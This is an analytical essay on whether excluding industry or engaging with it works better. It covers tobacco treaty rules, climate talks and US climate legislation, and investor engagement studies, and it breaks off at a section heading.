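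The index depends heavily on its authors' judgement of government policy. The Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* reports that New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, the steepest drop the index has recorded. It fell partly because its government had repealed strong tobacco laws and cited industry arguments for doing so. The New Zealand Cancer Society wrote the New Zealand section of the index report, according to RNZ (2025). The responsible minister, Casey Costello, denied that the industry had any role in health policy and accused the society of caring more about criticising companies than about reducing smoking.

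The Cancer Society may well be right about New Zealand. But if a country loses points for weakening its tobacco laws, researchers cannot use its score to show that resisting the industry leads to stronger laws, because the score already depends partly on those laws.

WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (March 2026) synthesizes six interviews with tobacco control advocates. The table lists the obstacles in five of the countries they discussed, alongside each country's place in the index.

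| Country | Place in 2025 index | Main obstacle, according to advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5th | Ministries largely follow the rule, but parliament still contests it |
| Iran | 7th | The state has economic ties to tobacco |
| Thailand | 24th | The state has economic ties to tobacco |
| Peru | 43rd | Rival bills and delays in the legislature |
| Nigeria | 54th | Weak institutions, and threats against campaigners |

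Iran ranks near the top of the index, yet the six advocates interviewed describe a conflict of interest inside the state that no disclosure rule can remove. They are a small and one-sided sample, but they agree with the earlier studies that the rule is weakest outside health ministries. They add that it often does not cover legislators at all.

### Does the rule reduce smoking?

No study seems to have shown that Article 5.3 itself lowers smoking or strengthens tobacco laws. In their 2022 editorial *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, Ralston, Bialous and Collin, who support the rule, acknowledged the "limited evidence base" for its effectiveness at national level.

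Governments that care about smoking are more likely both to keep tobacco companies at a distance and to raise tobacco taxes, so a correlation between the two would not show that exclusion led to higher taxes. The treaty also asks for taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws, so even a fall in smoking that the treaty caused would be little evidence that its clause on industry contact works. A better test would be to follow similar countries that adopted binding rules on contact at different times, and check whether companies then had less success in delaying laws. Peru's recent law might eventually make a useful case.

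The argument for the rule therefore rests mainly on the industry's past conduct, which is strong evidence that companies exploited contact with officials but weaker evidence that these rules stop them. Because the rate of implementation is low, supporters can say that hardly anyone has tried the full version, but they also cannot credit it with much of the progress so far.

One achievement that Ralston, Bialous and Collin identify is that many officials, including some who still want to consult tobacco companies, now accept that these companies have a basic conflict of interest with public health. Campaigners against other industries, such as fossil fuels, also cite the clause as a precedent. But the interviews show how little this change in thinking about the tobacco industry can affect what a trade ministry does.

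### Secrecy and taint

Jacob's article is the most detailed attack on how the parties have used Article 5.3. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prompted and supported the article. Jacob sympathises with the treaty's health goals but thinks its conferences have become secretive and punish people for even slight association with the industry.

The secrecy complaint concerns the meetings where delegates do most of the detailed work, which were public by default under the treaty's rules. In 2012 the conference closed almost all of them to the public and the press while admitting approved campaign groups, and in 2014 it changed its rules to allow this. In 2016 it stopped keeping word-for-word records of these meetings, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn which country proposed what.

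Delegates closed meetings to the public to keep tobacco companies out. A Ugandan delegate recalled in 2014 that members of some delegations had been unable to contribute because the companies were watching from the public seats. Companies might use what they heard to pressure those delegates' governments. But an Australian delegate pointed out that closed meetings had also kept out students, academics and other members of civil society.

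Jacob's complaint is weaker than it was in 2018, but governments can still close the meetings that matter most. For the 2025 conference, accredited journalists could attend public sessions, and "open" sessions unless governments decided otherwise, according to the WHO FCTC's *Information for media*. The organisers planned to stream some sessions online, but the two first-day events marked for webcast in the WHO FCTC's *Preliminary Journal* (2025) were outside the official proceedings.

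The complaint about taint concerns which organisations may take part. The conference twice refused observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation. Jacob attributes this solely to Interpol's cooperation with tobacco companies in tracking shipments. In 2014 the conference also rejected the World Farmers' Organisation, though one purpose of the treaty is to help tobacco farmers find other ways to earn a living.

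The tobacco control movement has a reply to each case. Fooks and colleagues describe how companies used governments' worries about smuggling to get close to finance ministries and influence taxes. Norway's finance ministry, for example, used industry information on smuggling when setting tobacco taxes, despite doubts about its accuracy. As for the farmers, Kenya's delegate, speaking for the African region, argued that the organisation had shown no expertise in moving farmers to other crops and could become a way in for the industry. That fear was reasonable because, according to Tobacco Tactics, the major cigarette manufacturers had set up and run their own growers' association.

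These replies justify caution about whom to admit, but they do not show that the World Farmers' Organisation was a front. Excluding Interpol is also hard to defend on grounds of expertise. Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* notes that the treaty's separate agreement on smuggling allows for some dealings with the industry and calls for "maximum possible transparency" when they occur. A narrower rule could have let Interpol give evidence in public while requiring it to disclose its links to companies and stay out of decisions about health policy.

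### The harm-reduction objection

Some researchers and advocates think the rule does the most damage in the debate over harm reduction, which means encouraging smokers who do not quit nicotine to switch to products that don't burn tobacco, such as e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches or the Swedish snus discussed earlier. Tobacco companies sell many of these products and would profit from laxer rules on them. But the products might still save lives, so it is dangerous to judge whether claims about them are true by who benefits.

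One item on the agenda for the 2025 conference shows the problem. It called for measures to protect tobacco policy "in light of the tobacco industry's narrative on 'harm reduction'" (WHO FCTC, *Journal No. 5*, 2025). Clive Bates, a former director of the British anti-smoking charity ASH, complained that the paper prepared for this item treated harm reduction, a serious public health strategy, as a form of industry interference. He pointed out that several governments and respected organisations supported the strategy (*THR Advocates Criticize COP11 Transparency, Agenda*, in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter).

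Article 5.3 does not bar independent scientists from presenting evidence about vaping, or governments from considering it. Yet when Saint Kitts and Nevis, a full party to the treaty, put its own proposal before the conference, a coalition of tobacco control groups gave it a mock "Dirty Ashtray Award" for doing so. If delegates expect colleagues to treat an argument as proof of industry influence, some will keep quiet even when no rule requires it.

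Tobacco control campaigners reply that the industry pays for much of the advocacy. Tobacco Tactics traces the World Vapers' Alliance, which presents itself as a voice for consumers, to a group that has taken tobacco money. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* comes from another critic of the conference, an organisation that receives grants from a body funded by Philip Morris International. Such links are a good reason to check a group's claims and to doubt that it represents ordinary vapers.

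The officials who screen applicants for observer status at the conference now look for commercial interests in e-cigarettes as well as in tobacco. This makes sense if the aim is to keep sellers away from decisions about their products, but it also makes organisations with useful knowledge of vaping more likely to be rejected.

The guidelines partly address this problem by recommending that governments demand accurate information from companies. A regulator could demand a manufacturer's laboratory data on an e-cigarette, pay an independent laboratory to repeat the tests, and publish both sets of results, all without including the manufacturer in the discussion. But Fooks and colleagues found that countries systematically neglected the recommendations that would help them monitor the industry. A government that excludes companies without also demanding their data protects itself from lobbying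 but may learn less about new products.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its head was Derek Yach, a public health specialist who had led WHO's early work on the tobacco treaty and so could have given the company more credibility with its critics than almost anyone else.

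Yach argued that around a billion people still smoked, and that governments and charities were spending far too little on helping them stop. The foundation would pay for research on quitting and on less harmful products, and would help tobacco farmers find other work. He argued that its legal structure would keep PMI from controlling the research. On this view, it would be wasteful to refuse money because of its source when it could save lives.

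The shortage of money was real and persists. Governments reporting on the treaty in 2025 most often named too few staff, too little money and industry interference as their main obstacles, according to FDI's *Governments endorse new decisions*.

WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments and the public health community to do the same. It pointed out that PMI was still selling cigarettes and fighting the laws that reduced smoking, and said the company could start by supporting those laws if it wanted a smoke-free world. WHO also cited the guidelines on Article 5.3, which warn against partnerships with anyone working to further the industry's interests. This objection applied even with a legal guarantee that PMI could not direct individual studies, because the company could benefit from the association whatever the studies found.

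Foundation-funded researchers also faced journals that had stopped considering research funded by tobacco companies. *PLOS Medicine* announced this policy in 2010, and the *BMJ* followed in 2013. The *BMJ* had previously published such research because its editors thought readers could judge it for themselves if they knew who had funded it. The editors changed their minds because the industry had used research to create doubt about the harm its products caused, and publication in a respected journal made that research more persuasive.

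A ban of this kind is easy to apply and denies companies the journal's prestige, but it excludes good studies along with bad ones. Suppose a company and a university each run a trial of the same e-cigarette, with the same methods and published data. The journal would consider only the university's trial, even if the company's was larger. Disclosure would keep both trials available, but readers would have to detect bias that may come from the choice of question or from trials the company never published. Given tobacco companies' record on research, editors had good reason not to rely on disclosure, but they would have less reason to extend the ban to an industry without such a record.

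The foundation did not last in the form Yach had planned. PMI reduced its annual pledge in 2020, and Yach left the following year. In 2023 the company paid the foundation a final $122.5 million and ended their agreement. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and said it would take no more money from the industry.

The funding agreement has ended, but Tobacco Tactics reports that the renamed organisation still operates on PMI's money. It also reports that the organisation gave $127,308 in 2024 to the owner of *Filter*, a magazine that published criticism of the 2025 conference. The grant does not prove that PMI chose the magazine or influenced its articles. WHO's refusal probably limited the standing PMI gained from the foundation, but it also discouraged researchers from using the money to help people quit, and nobody has measured either effect.

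## What did climate advocates gain by giving oil executives a seat?

The UN climate convention has no equivalent of Article 5.3, and for years many prominent climate advocates did not want one. They doubted that anyone could pass a climate law over the objections of large polluters, or replace fossil fuels without help from the companies that sold them. They acted on this belief in the US Congress between 2007 and 2010, and at the annual UN climate talks, which oil companies still attend.

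### The US Climate Action Partnership

Bartosiewicz and Miley's *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), a history based on more than 75 interviews, traces the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to conversations in 2004 between the chief executive of General Electric and the heads of two environmental groups. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007) lists four environmental organisations among the founders: the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the World Resources Institute and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change. The other ten founders were companies, including BP America, the coal-burning utility Duke Energy and the equipment maker Caterpillar. ConocoPhillips and Shell joined later, and by the end of 2008 the coalition had 32 members. Members took part at chief-executive level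 and paid up to $100,000 a year.

After the Senate voted down climate bills in 2003 and 2005, the environmental groups hoped corporate support would win over Republicans and coal-state lawmakers. The companies expected regulation anyway, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in April 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate carbon dioxide. They preferred a single national system they had helped design. "You're either at the table or on the menu," said Michael Parr, who handled government affairs for DuPont, another founder.

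After two years of talks, USCAP published its *Blueprint for Legislative Action* in January 2009. It recommended cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and lets companies trade permits to pollute. The members agreed on cuts of up to 80% from 2005 levels by 2050. They also agreed that companies should get many permits free at first and be allowed to use offsets, which count emission cuts made elsewhere towards a company's own obligation. The National Wildlife Federation left the coalition before publication because it wanted a stronger plan.

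### What the House bill contained

Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey used the blueprint as a foundation for their climate bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, making it the first comprehensive limit on carbon emissions to pass either chamber. The bill would have failed if four members had switched sides, so corporate backing could have been decisive even if it changed very few votes.

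The environmental groups had given up a lot by then. They had entered the USCAP talks wanting emissions in 2020 to be 25 to 40% below the 1990 level. The House bill's 2020 target was 17% below the 2005 level, which was about the same as the 1990 level because US emissions had risen by nearly 20% between 1990 and 2005. The bill also gave away 85% of the permits, though Barack Obama had campaigned on selling all of them. Greenpeace, which had called an early draft a good first step, opposed the version that came out of committee.

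USCAP was not responsible for all of these concessions. Waxman needed the votes of Democrats from coal states, who would have demanded free permits for their utilities even without the coalition. EDF and its partners also knew what they were accepting and why, which makes this look more like compromise than co-optation.

The companies in USCAP were less committed to the deal than the environmental groups were. Many also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce or the National Association of Manufacturers, all of which opposed climate legislation. Caterpillar withdrew its support for the bill on the day of the House vote, and ConocoPhillips also publicly opposed it.

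In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP, while Shell stayed (Petroleum News, *BP, Conoco drop out of USCAP; Shell stays*, 2010). The departing oil companies complained mostly about how the bill divided the costs. Refiners would get 2% of the permits, enough to cover only about half of their refining emissions (Power Magazine, *Three Firms Quit USCAP*). A BP spokesman objected that concessions to coal would hold back demand for natural gas (AFP, *Companies leave US climate coalition*, 2010). ConocoPhillips (2010) praised its former partners and said leaving would help it seek fair treatment for the transport sector and promote gas.

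### Why the Senate bill died

A Senate bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 seats until January 2010, when they lost one in Massachusetts. Several of their senators came from coal or oil states. Unemployment was high, and President Obama had put health care first. The conservative Tea Party movement attacked the House bill as "cap and tax". The oil and gas industry spent a record $175 million on lobbying in 2009.

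Senators John Kerry, Joe Lieberman and Lindsey Graham tried to write a bill that offered Republicans more nuclear power and offshore drilling. Graham, the only Republican of the three, later backed out. The explosion of a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 made drilling much harder to offer, and in July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill.

Prediction-market odds of a US climate law had been falling since the summer of 2009, according to *Learning from past climate policy failures*. The oil companies' exits in February 2010 therefore cannot have started the decline, though they may have made it worse.

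In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the coalition was lopsided from the start. A company could bargain for favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association fought the resulting bill. But if an environmental group publicly demanded tougher terms than it had agreed to, the coalition would collapse. The environmental groups also needed a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions.

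Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for health care reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. The Health Care for America Now network had spent $47 million organising unions and community groups across the country, and it kept pressing Democrats to pass the bill after they lost the Massachusetts Senate seat. The climate campaign spent more but had no comparable network. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because health care had been a Democratic priority for decades and had fewer opponents within the party.

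Eric Pooley, who had written a book on the climate campaign before joining EDF, replied in Grist, an environmental magazine. He argued that USCAP had broken corporate America's "de facto veto" over climate legislation and was the biggest reason the House bill passed. He said the campaigners had always known they also needed outside pressure, but had tried and failed to build it. "The real problem was execution, not strategy," he wrote. Skocpol answered, also in Grist, that the campaign had a bad game plan and had not come close to winning.

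Pooley is probably right about the House. But USCAP's founders had also assumed that business could bring Republican votes, and in the Senate it brought none. NRDC nearly concedes this in its post-mortem, published by Grist (2010). Kerry and Lieberman negotiated for months with utilities and oil companies and broadened industry support for their bill, but the trade associations' backing did not bring more senators.

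### What the coalition discouraged

USCAP's deal also affected how its members treated other climate proposals. In December 2009 the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins introduced a 39-page bill that would auction every permit and return most of the money to households. Large environmental groups saw it as a distraction. Bartosiewicz and Miley quote Betsy Taylor, who ran a campaign group that was considering the idea, as saying that EDF's president, Fred Krupp, told her in 2008, "That would be a disaster."

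This is a fairly clear case of conformity pressure, although the pressure came from other environmentalists whose strategy depended on a deal with companies. The Cantwell-Collins bill might well have failed anyway, since the utilities never supported it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned Bartosiewicz and Miley's history, had also supported groups that favoured this approach, though it gave the two journalists full editorial freedom.

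Working with executives may also have closed off a way to pass a climate bill, though this is harder to assess. In March 2009 Reid suggested using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. According to Pooley's book, Krupp and Duke Energy's chief executive talked him out of it. The procedure probably wasn't available anyway. Skocpol reports that more than two dozen Democratic senators voted the following month to rule it out for climate legislation.

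Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity complained that the groups "sat down with industry when they weren't threatened". The companies did face some threat, since the prospect of EPA regulation was one reason they joined the talks. But that threat was weaker than the lawsuits that led cigarette companies to negotiate in 1997. Once the economy and the politics changed, the companies in the climate talks had less reason to fear that a tougher law would follow if this one failed.

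### Why the UN talks have no general conflict-of-interest rule

Member governments of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). Some of the convention's committees require members to declare financial interests and step aside from decisions that affect those interests. But these rules do not cover national delegates, observers or companies that sponsor the conferences, according to *Who controls COP30* (2025), an analysis by the anti-corruption research centre U4.

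Oil companies can attend the UN climate talks partly because the climate convention, agreed in 1992, has no clause that treats any industry as an opponent of its aims. Any organisation "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" can attend unless a third of the governments present object, and oil companies and their trade associations easily qualify.

Adding a rule now would also be hard. The parties have never agreed on a procedure for majority voting, partly because oil-exporting countries resisted it in the 1990s. Decisions therefore require consensus, so a few governments can block a rule that most others want. Some of those governments own oil companies, and a ban on the industry's representatives could exclude their own officials. The tobacco treaty's members had similar trouble when they tried to restrict national delegations, even though they could build on Article 5.3.

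### Christiana Figueres changes her mind

Christiana Figueres ran the UN climate convention's secretariat from 2010 to 2016 and helped bring about the 2015 Paris Agreement. For years she argued for including oil companies because she believed the world economy could not stop using fossil fuels without their constructive participation. They had money and engineering skill, and she was willing to support them while they changed their business.

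In July 2023 Figueres withdrew the argument in an article for Al Jazeera, *I thought fossil fuel firms could change. I was wrong*. She wrote that oil companies could have spent their recent record profits on renewable energy and on cutting their own pollution. Instead, they were paying higher dividends, buying back shares, planning new exploration and, in some countries, lobbying against clean energy policies. She allowed for exceptions but thought the trend was clear. She now believed that the transition would happen "with the fossil fuel industry or without them", because renewable energy had become so cheap.

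That September, she put a condition on her earlier, general invitation to the industry. According to The Nation's *Exclude Fossil Fuel Firms From COP 28*, she said that companies should stay away from the talks if they came only to obstruct. But she still hoped that a few would lead the others, and had gained confidence in the oil executive who was about to preside over the next conference.

Amy Westervelt's climate news site, Drilled, published a harsher assessment. Its author reported meeting hundreds of people who had used Figueres's words to justify working with the industry. This is one reporter's recollection, but it is plausible that the industry gained legitimacy this way. An endorsement from the UN's top climate official could help oil companies for years, and she could not take it back from everyone who had relied on it.

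### COP28 and the oil companies' charter

The United Arab Emirates hosted COP28 in Dubai in late 2023 and chose Sultan Al Jaber, the head of its national oil company, Adnoc, as president. The role gave him much more than a seat at the talks, because a COP president shapes the agenda and brokers the final deal. Adnoc was planning to greatly expand oil and gas production at the time. Journalists obtained briefing notes suggesting that the hosts planned to discuss oil and gas deals at climate meetings, which Al Jaber denied.

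A draft text released near the end of COP28 included no commitment to phase out fossil fuels. Al Gore, the former US vice president, said it read as if the oil exporters' group OPEC had "dictated it word for word" (Hetzner, *Climate activist Al Gore blasts COP28 outcome as biggest failure in history*, 2023). After many governments protested, the final text called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". It set no date for ending their use, but it was the first COP decision to call for a move away from fossil fuels as a whole.

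Al Jaber's defenders can reasonably argue that an oil executive was well placed to get Gulf states to accept those words. But the sequence of events is also consistent with angry governments forcing the presidency to improve a weak draft. We cannot know whether another president would have secured the same words, and they are not binding. Suba (2026) writes in *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence* that COP30 in Brazil, two years later, failed to confront fossil fuels.

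Al Jaber's other achievement was the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, which 50 companies, many of them state-owned, signed at the conference. They promised to end routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas) and bring methane emissions from production close to zero by 2030, and to reach net-zero emissions from their own operations by 2050. Methane traps a lot of heat, so the methane pledge would be a real gain if the companies kept it.

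The charter does not cover emissions from customers burning the oil and gas, which make up most of the total. Suppose a company's operations emit 15 units a year and its customers emit 85. If the company eliminates its own emissions but sells 20% more fuel, the total rises from 100 units to 102, and the company has still kept its promise.

Some signatories have continued to fight climate policy. TotalEnergies and ExxonMobil both signed the charter, and *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (Kick Big Polluters Out, 2026) lists both among the groups at the talks with the most obstructive lobbying scores. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, accuses TotalEnergies of lobbying aggressively against efforts to curb methane, one of the gases the charter is meant to cut. These are campaigners' judgements, and a company could reduce leaks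 from its own wells while opposing a law that required it to. To find out what the charter has achieved, researchers would have to measure methane and flaring at signatories' sites and compare the results with measurements from similar companies that did not sign.

### Counting lobbyists

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, publishes the best-known figures on the industry's presence. For COP28 to COP30, it counted people on the participant lists who had ties to fossil fuel companies or groups that represent them. For COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, it counted organisations instead.

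| Conference | What the coalition counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | People tied to fossil fuel interests | About 2,450 |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | People tied to fossil fuel interests | About 1,770 |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | People tied to fossil fuel interests | More than 1,600 |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | Organisations with poor climate lobbying records | 103, including 60 from the fossil fuel industry |

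The coalition chose the 103 using scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates how companies and trade associations lobby on climate policy. This brought in banks, food companies and Amazon, which the earlier method would mostly have left out. It would also miss an oil company that InfluenceMap had not scored. (The published categories add up to 105, so either two groups appear twice or someone made a mistake.)

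The 103 organisations had roughly 500 delegates in total, judging by the coalition's breakdown of their badges. The evidence does not show that the number of fossil fuel lobbyists fell by two-thirds in a year. Even the decline from COP28 to COP30 means little, because COP28 was by far the largest of the three conferences.

Sabido's separate count of fossil fuel representatives on European delegations can be compared with COP30. Italy brought 50 to COP31, up from 12 at COP30, while France brought 17, down from 22. The European Commission brought none for the third year in a row. These figures suggest that a government can keep lobbyists off its delegation without a new UN rule, though the Commission has not promised to continue doing so.

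A large delegation does not prove that its members changed anything. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to bring oil executives and to resist a phase-out, and they might resist just as hard if the executives stayed at home. Some of the people counted may spend the conference at trade events, away from the negotiators. The coalition's 100-to-1 comparison between all 103 groups and the delegation from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines mostly reflects how few people a small island state can send.

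Anderson (2026), in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*, quotes a campaigner with a different objection, that letting polluters influence the talks gives them "legitimacy to continue with business as usual". A company could gain this legitimacy at a COP without changing the negotiated text.

Transparency International's *Fuelling Delay* offers better evidence on how companies exert influence. Its researchers interviewed 39 negotiators, observers and academics, and watched the talks at COP29 and at a preparatory meeting in Bonn. They concluded that fossil fuel interests had shaped the process, from the convention's basic rules to the outcomes of its conferences. They also found that nearly one in six COP29 participants had not disclosed who they worked for, and that many of these had links to national delegations.

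National delegations matter because they provide access. Of the delegates in the COP31 count, 31 belonged to countries' official negotiating teams. Another 222 had "party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests. According to Sabido, these badges let oil and gas executives into private negotiating spaces. Companies can also sponsor a conference or share consultants with the presidency. Interviews can reveal routes like these, but not how a particular decision would have turned out without them, and Transparency International was already campaigning for tighter rules.

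### A conference without the lobbyists

In April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference in the Colombian port of Santa Marta on moving away from fossil fuels. The organisers excluded fossil fuel lobbyists and invited only countries that already supported the goal. "If you couldn't commit to phase out, you couldn't come," Mark Campanale of the think tank Carbon Tracker told Wright and Symons in *Time to move forward, or be left behind*.

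Fifty-seven countries took part, according to Mongabay, an environmental news service. They included large producers such as Canada, Norway, Brazil and Australia. The hosts did not invite the United States, Russia, China or the United Arab Emirates. The United States, Russia and China produced about 45% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024.

Participants said they spent less time debating whether to act and more time discussing how. The conference launched a scientific panel to advise governments, and countries agreed to work on national road maps that would cover the fossil fuels they produce, including those they export. France published a plan to stop using coal by 2030, oil by 2045 and gas for energy by 2050, though it mostly brought together existing measures. The conference produced no financial commitments or deadlines.

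It is hard to attribute the better discussions to the absence of lobbyists, because the hosts made other changes that could each have made the meeting more productive. They also left out the governments most likely to object. Delegates could not open their laptops, so they had to talk instead of reading out prepared positions, and they were not negotiating a binding text.

Excluding lobbyists did not keep the industry's interests out either. Many participants wanted to restrict investor-state dispute settlement, a system that lets foreign companies seek compensation when a government's policies hurt their investments. In their closing summary, the hosts said only that some participants "perceived" it as a barrier. Campaigners blamed the weak wording on the Dutch government. Drilled reports that the Netherlands has 70 investment treaties with such provisions. Several of the countries present,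 including Canada, Norway and Brazil, are still expanding their production.

Juliana Peña-Niño of the Natural Resource Governance Institute thought leaving out the obstructive powers had made the talks more productive. But she called the absence of national oil companies a crucial omission, because governments can hardly plan an exit from oil without the companies that produce it for them. The new scientific panel will exclude lobbyists from membership but take advice from a separate group that includes industry. The next conference, which Tuvalu and Ireland will host in April 2027, will have to decide whether state oil companies can contribute in a similar way.

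## Do investors cut emissions more by talking to companies or by selling their shares?

Investors offer better evidence than COP28, because we can't observe what would have happened there under a different president. Investors deal with hundreds of companies at once and often leave a record of which ones they approached and when, so researchers can compare those companies with similar ones that the investors left alone. In one case, researchers chose at random which companies would be approached.

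In Hirschman's terms, an investor who objects to a company's emissions can exit by selling the shares, or use voice by keeping them and arguing for change. The studies favour voice, though less strongly than its advocates tend to suggest. Investors who talk to companies get more climate pledges, but the evidence on whether they get lower emissions is mixed.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

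Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose investors press a group of steelmakers, whose average emissions then fall from 100 units to 90. Over the same years, emissions at other steelmakers fall from 80 to 74. The first group still pollutes more, but it cut 10 units while the others cut 6, so the method credits the investors with a cut of 4:

*(90 − 100) − (74 − 80) = −4*

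The 6 units are the change that would have happened anyway, for example because of new regulations or cheaper clean electricity. The method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the investors. That assumption fails if the investors picked steelmakers that were already planning to close a furnace. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate beforehand, and examine how the investors chose their targets.

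### The largest investor coalition

The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ began in December 2017, and by 2023 its more than 700 members together managed about $68 trillion. Small groups of members press each target company to set emission targets in line with the Paris Agreement, disclose its climate risks and make its board responsible for those risks. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) tested whether the companies responded.

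The coalition chose its targets in two ways, which helps with the selection problem. It first took the 100 largest emitters from a database, whether or not they seemed receptive. In June 2018 it added 61 companies, such as Walmart and BMW, that members picked on their own judgement. If investors favoured companies that were about to act anyway, the bias should appear mainly among those 61.

Hastreiter compared both groups with other large emitters in the same industries. He measured disclosure by using a language model to find the share of sentences about climate in 425 companies' annual reports. For emissions, he used data from 226 companies on the amount emitted per unit of product, such as a tonne of steel. The figures include customers' emissions where these are large, so an oil company could not score well just by cleaning up its own operations, which was possible under the COP28 charter.

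He found no detectable effect on disclosure or emissions between the launch and 2022. The estimate for emissions was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. But the coalition did not explicitly ask for emission cuts until 2023, so the study mostly shows that pressure to set targets had not yet lowered emissions.

The coalition did seem to affect the companies it targeted. The table shows how much more these companies lowered their planned emissions per unit of product than the comparison companies did, after adjusting for differences in national climate policy. The differences are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely companies in the same industry vary.

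| Target year | 100 largest emitters | Companies chosen by investors |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.00 | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| 2035 | 0.13 (could be chance) | 0.61 |
| 2050 | 0.42 (weak evidence) | 1.18 |

Most of the effect came from the companies that investors had chosen themselves. The investors may have known which companies were about to set targets, or they may have been good at spotting companies they could persuade. Some investors told Hastreiter that spotting such companies was part of the "art of engagement". The data cannot separate these explanations.

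Even if the investors deserve full credit, they changed companies' promises for 2035 and 2050 but not for 2025, when many of the executives making the promises might still have been in charge. Hastreiter also cites research that found no evidence that companies were penalised for missing their emission targets.

The coalition's growth did not seem to help either. Its members' average combined stake in the target companies rose from 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023, but companies in which members held larger stakes did not reliably respond more.

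Kevin Chuah, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied the same coalition and reached a more favourable conclusion. He found that engagement can reduce emissions, particularly alongside strong climate policy, according to *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*, a podcast episode from the Investor Group on Climate Change.

Hastreiter objects that Chuah and his co-authors did not examine how the coalition chose its targets, and used comparison companies that may have faced different obstacles. They also measured emissions relative to financial results, which can mislead. Suppose an oil company's emissions rise from 10 to 11 million tonnes while higher prices lift its revenue from $20 billion to $30 billion. Its emissions per dollar of revenue fall by more than a quarter, although it pollutes more. Something similar happened across the oil and gas industry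 in 2022.

This may not fully explain the disagreement, because Hastreiter also tried a revenue-based measure and still found no statistically significant effect, though the estimate pointed towards a reduction. According to the podcast's summary, Chuah counted emissions from suppliers and customers, but Hastreiter says the paper left them out. The two accounts may be describing different versions of the paper.

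Neither source is fully independent of the coalition. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies it with data, and a member of its steering committee led the podcast discussion. Hastreiter's result deserves more weight because he accounted more carefully for selection bias, but it covers only the coalition's first five years.

### BlackRock's private conversations

The asset manager BlackRock owns shares in thousands of companies, mostly through funds that track a stock index. These funds cannot easily sell a company's shares just because it pollutes, so BlackRock relies on voting and on private talks with executives and directors. It held nearly 7,000 of these talks about climate risk between 2020 and 2024.

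Derrien, Garel and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Risk Engagements*, compared companies that BlackRock engaged on climate in 2020 or 2021 with companies that it did not, over the two years before and after. They found that:

- Engaged companies became 4.4 percentage points more likely to commit to a science-based target, meaning one that an independent body checks against the goals of the Paris Agreement. Only about 1.5% of the sample had made such a commitment.
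- Companies that had never answered a widely used voluntary questionnaire on climate became 20 points more likely to answer it.
- Emissions per dollar of sales fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation.
- Total emissions did not detectably fall.

ECGI, a corporate governance institute, published a summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered nearly 6,000 engagements and reported that companies cut emissions from their operations and purchased energy by 7.5% a year. The July 2026 version finds no such cut, only the lower emissions per dollar.

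BlackRock chose which companies to talk to, so selection could again bias the results. Derrien and colleagues checked for this by looking at companies that BlackRock had engaged about social issues but never about the environment. If BlackRock tended to approach companies that were ready to improve, these should have become greener too. None of the changes was statistically significant. But the estimate for climate targets was very imprecise and, at 3.3 points, not far below the 4.4 points for companies engaged about climate. The check is more convincing for the questionnaire, where the estimate was close to zero.

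At companies it was engaging on climate, BlackRock was 3.4 percentage points more likely to support directors standing for election, relative to its other votes there, and 16 points less likely to support climate proposals that management opposed. So it gave less help to other shareholders who were publicly challenging the managers it was talking to in private.

Derrien and colleagues think BlackRock wanted to cooperate with managers and saw the proposals as too rigid. They also suggest it may have preferred to engage managers it already got on well with. Critics of engagement would expect the same pattern from an investor that had become too lenient with companies. The pattern also resembles how environmental groups in USCAP discouraged a rival climate bill to protect their deal with companies.

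When companies failed to act, BlackRock was more likely to approach them again. Its support for their directors also fell by about 4 points, although the evidence for this drop is weak. On these estimates, the drop roughly cancelled the extra support that engaged companies had been getting.

BlackRock's interest in talking to companies about climate also depended on US politics. The number of companies it engaged on climate fell from 1,435 in 2022 to 871 in 2024, as conservative politicians attacked investors for considering environmental and social issues. BlackRock also left Climate Action 100+.

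### A letter about being dropped from an index

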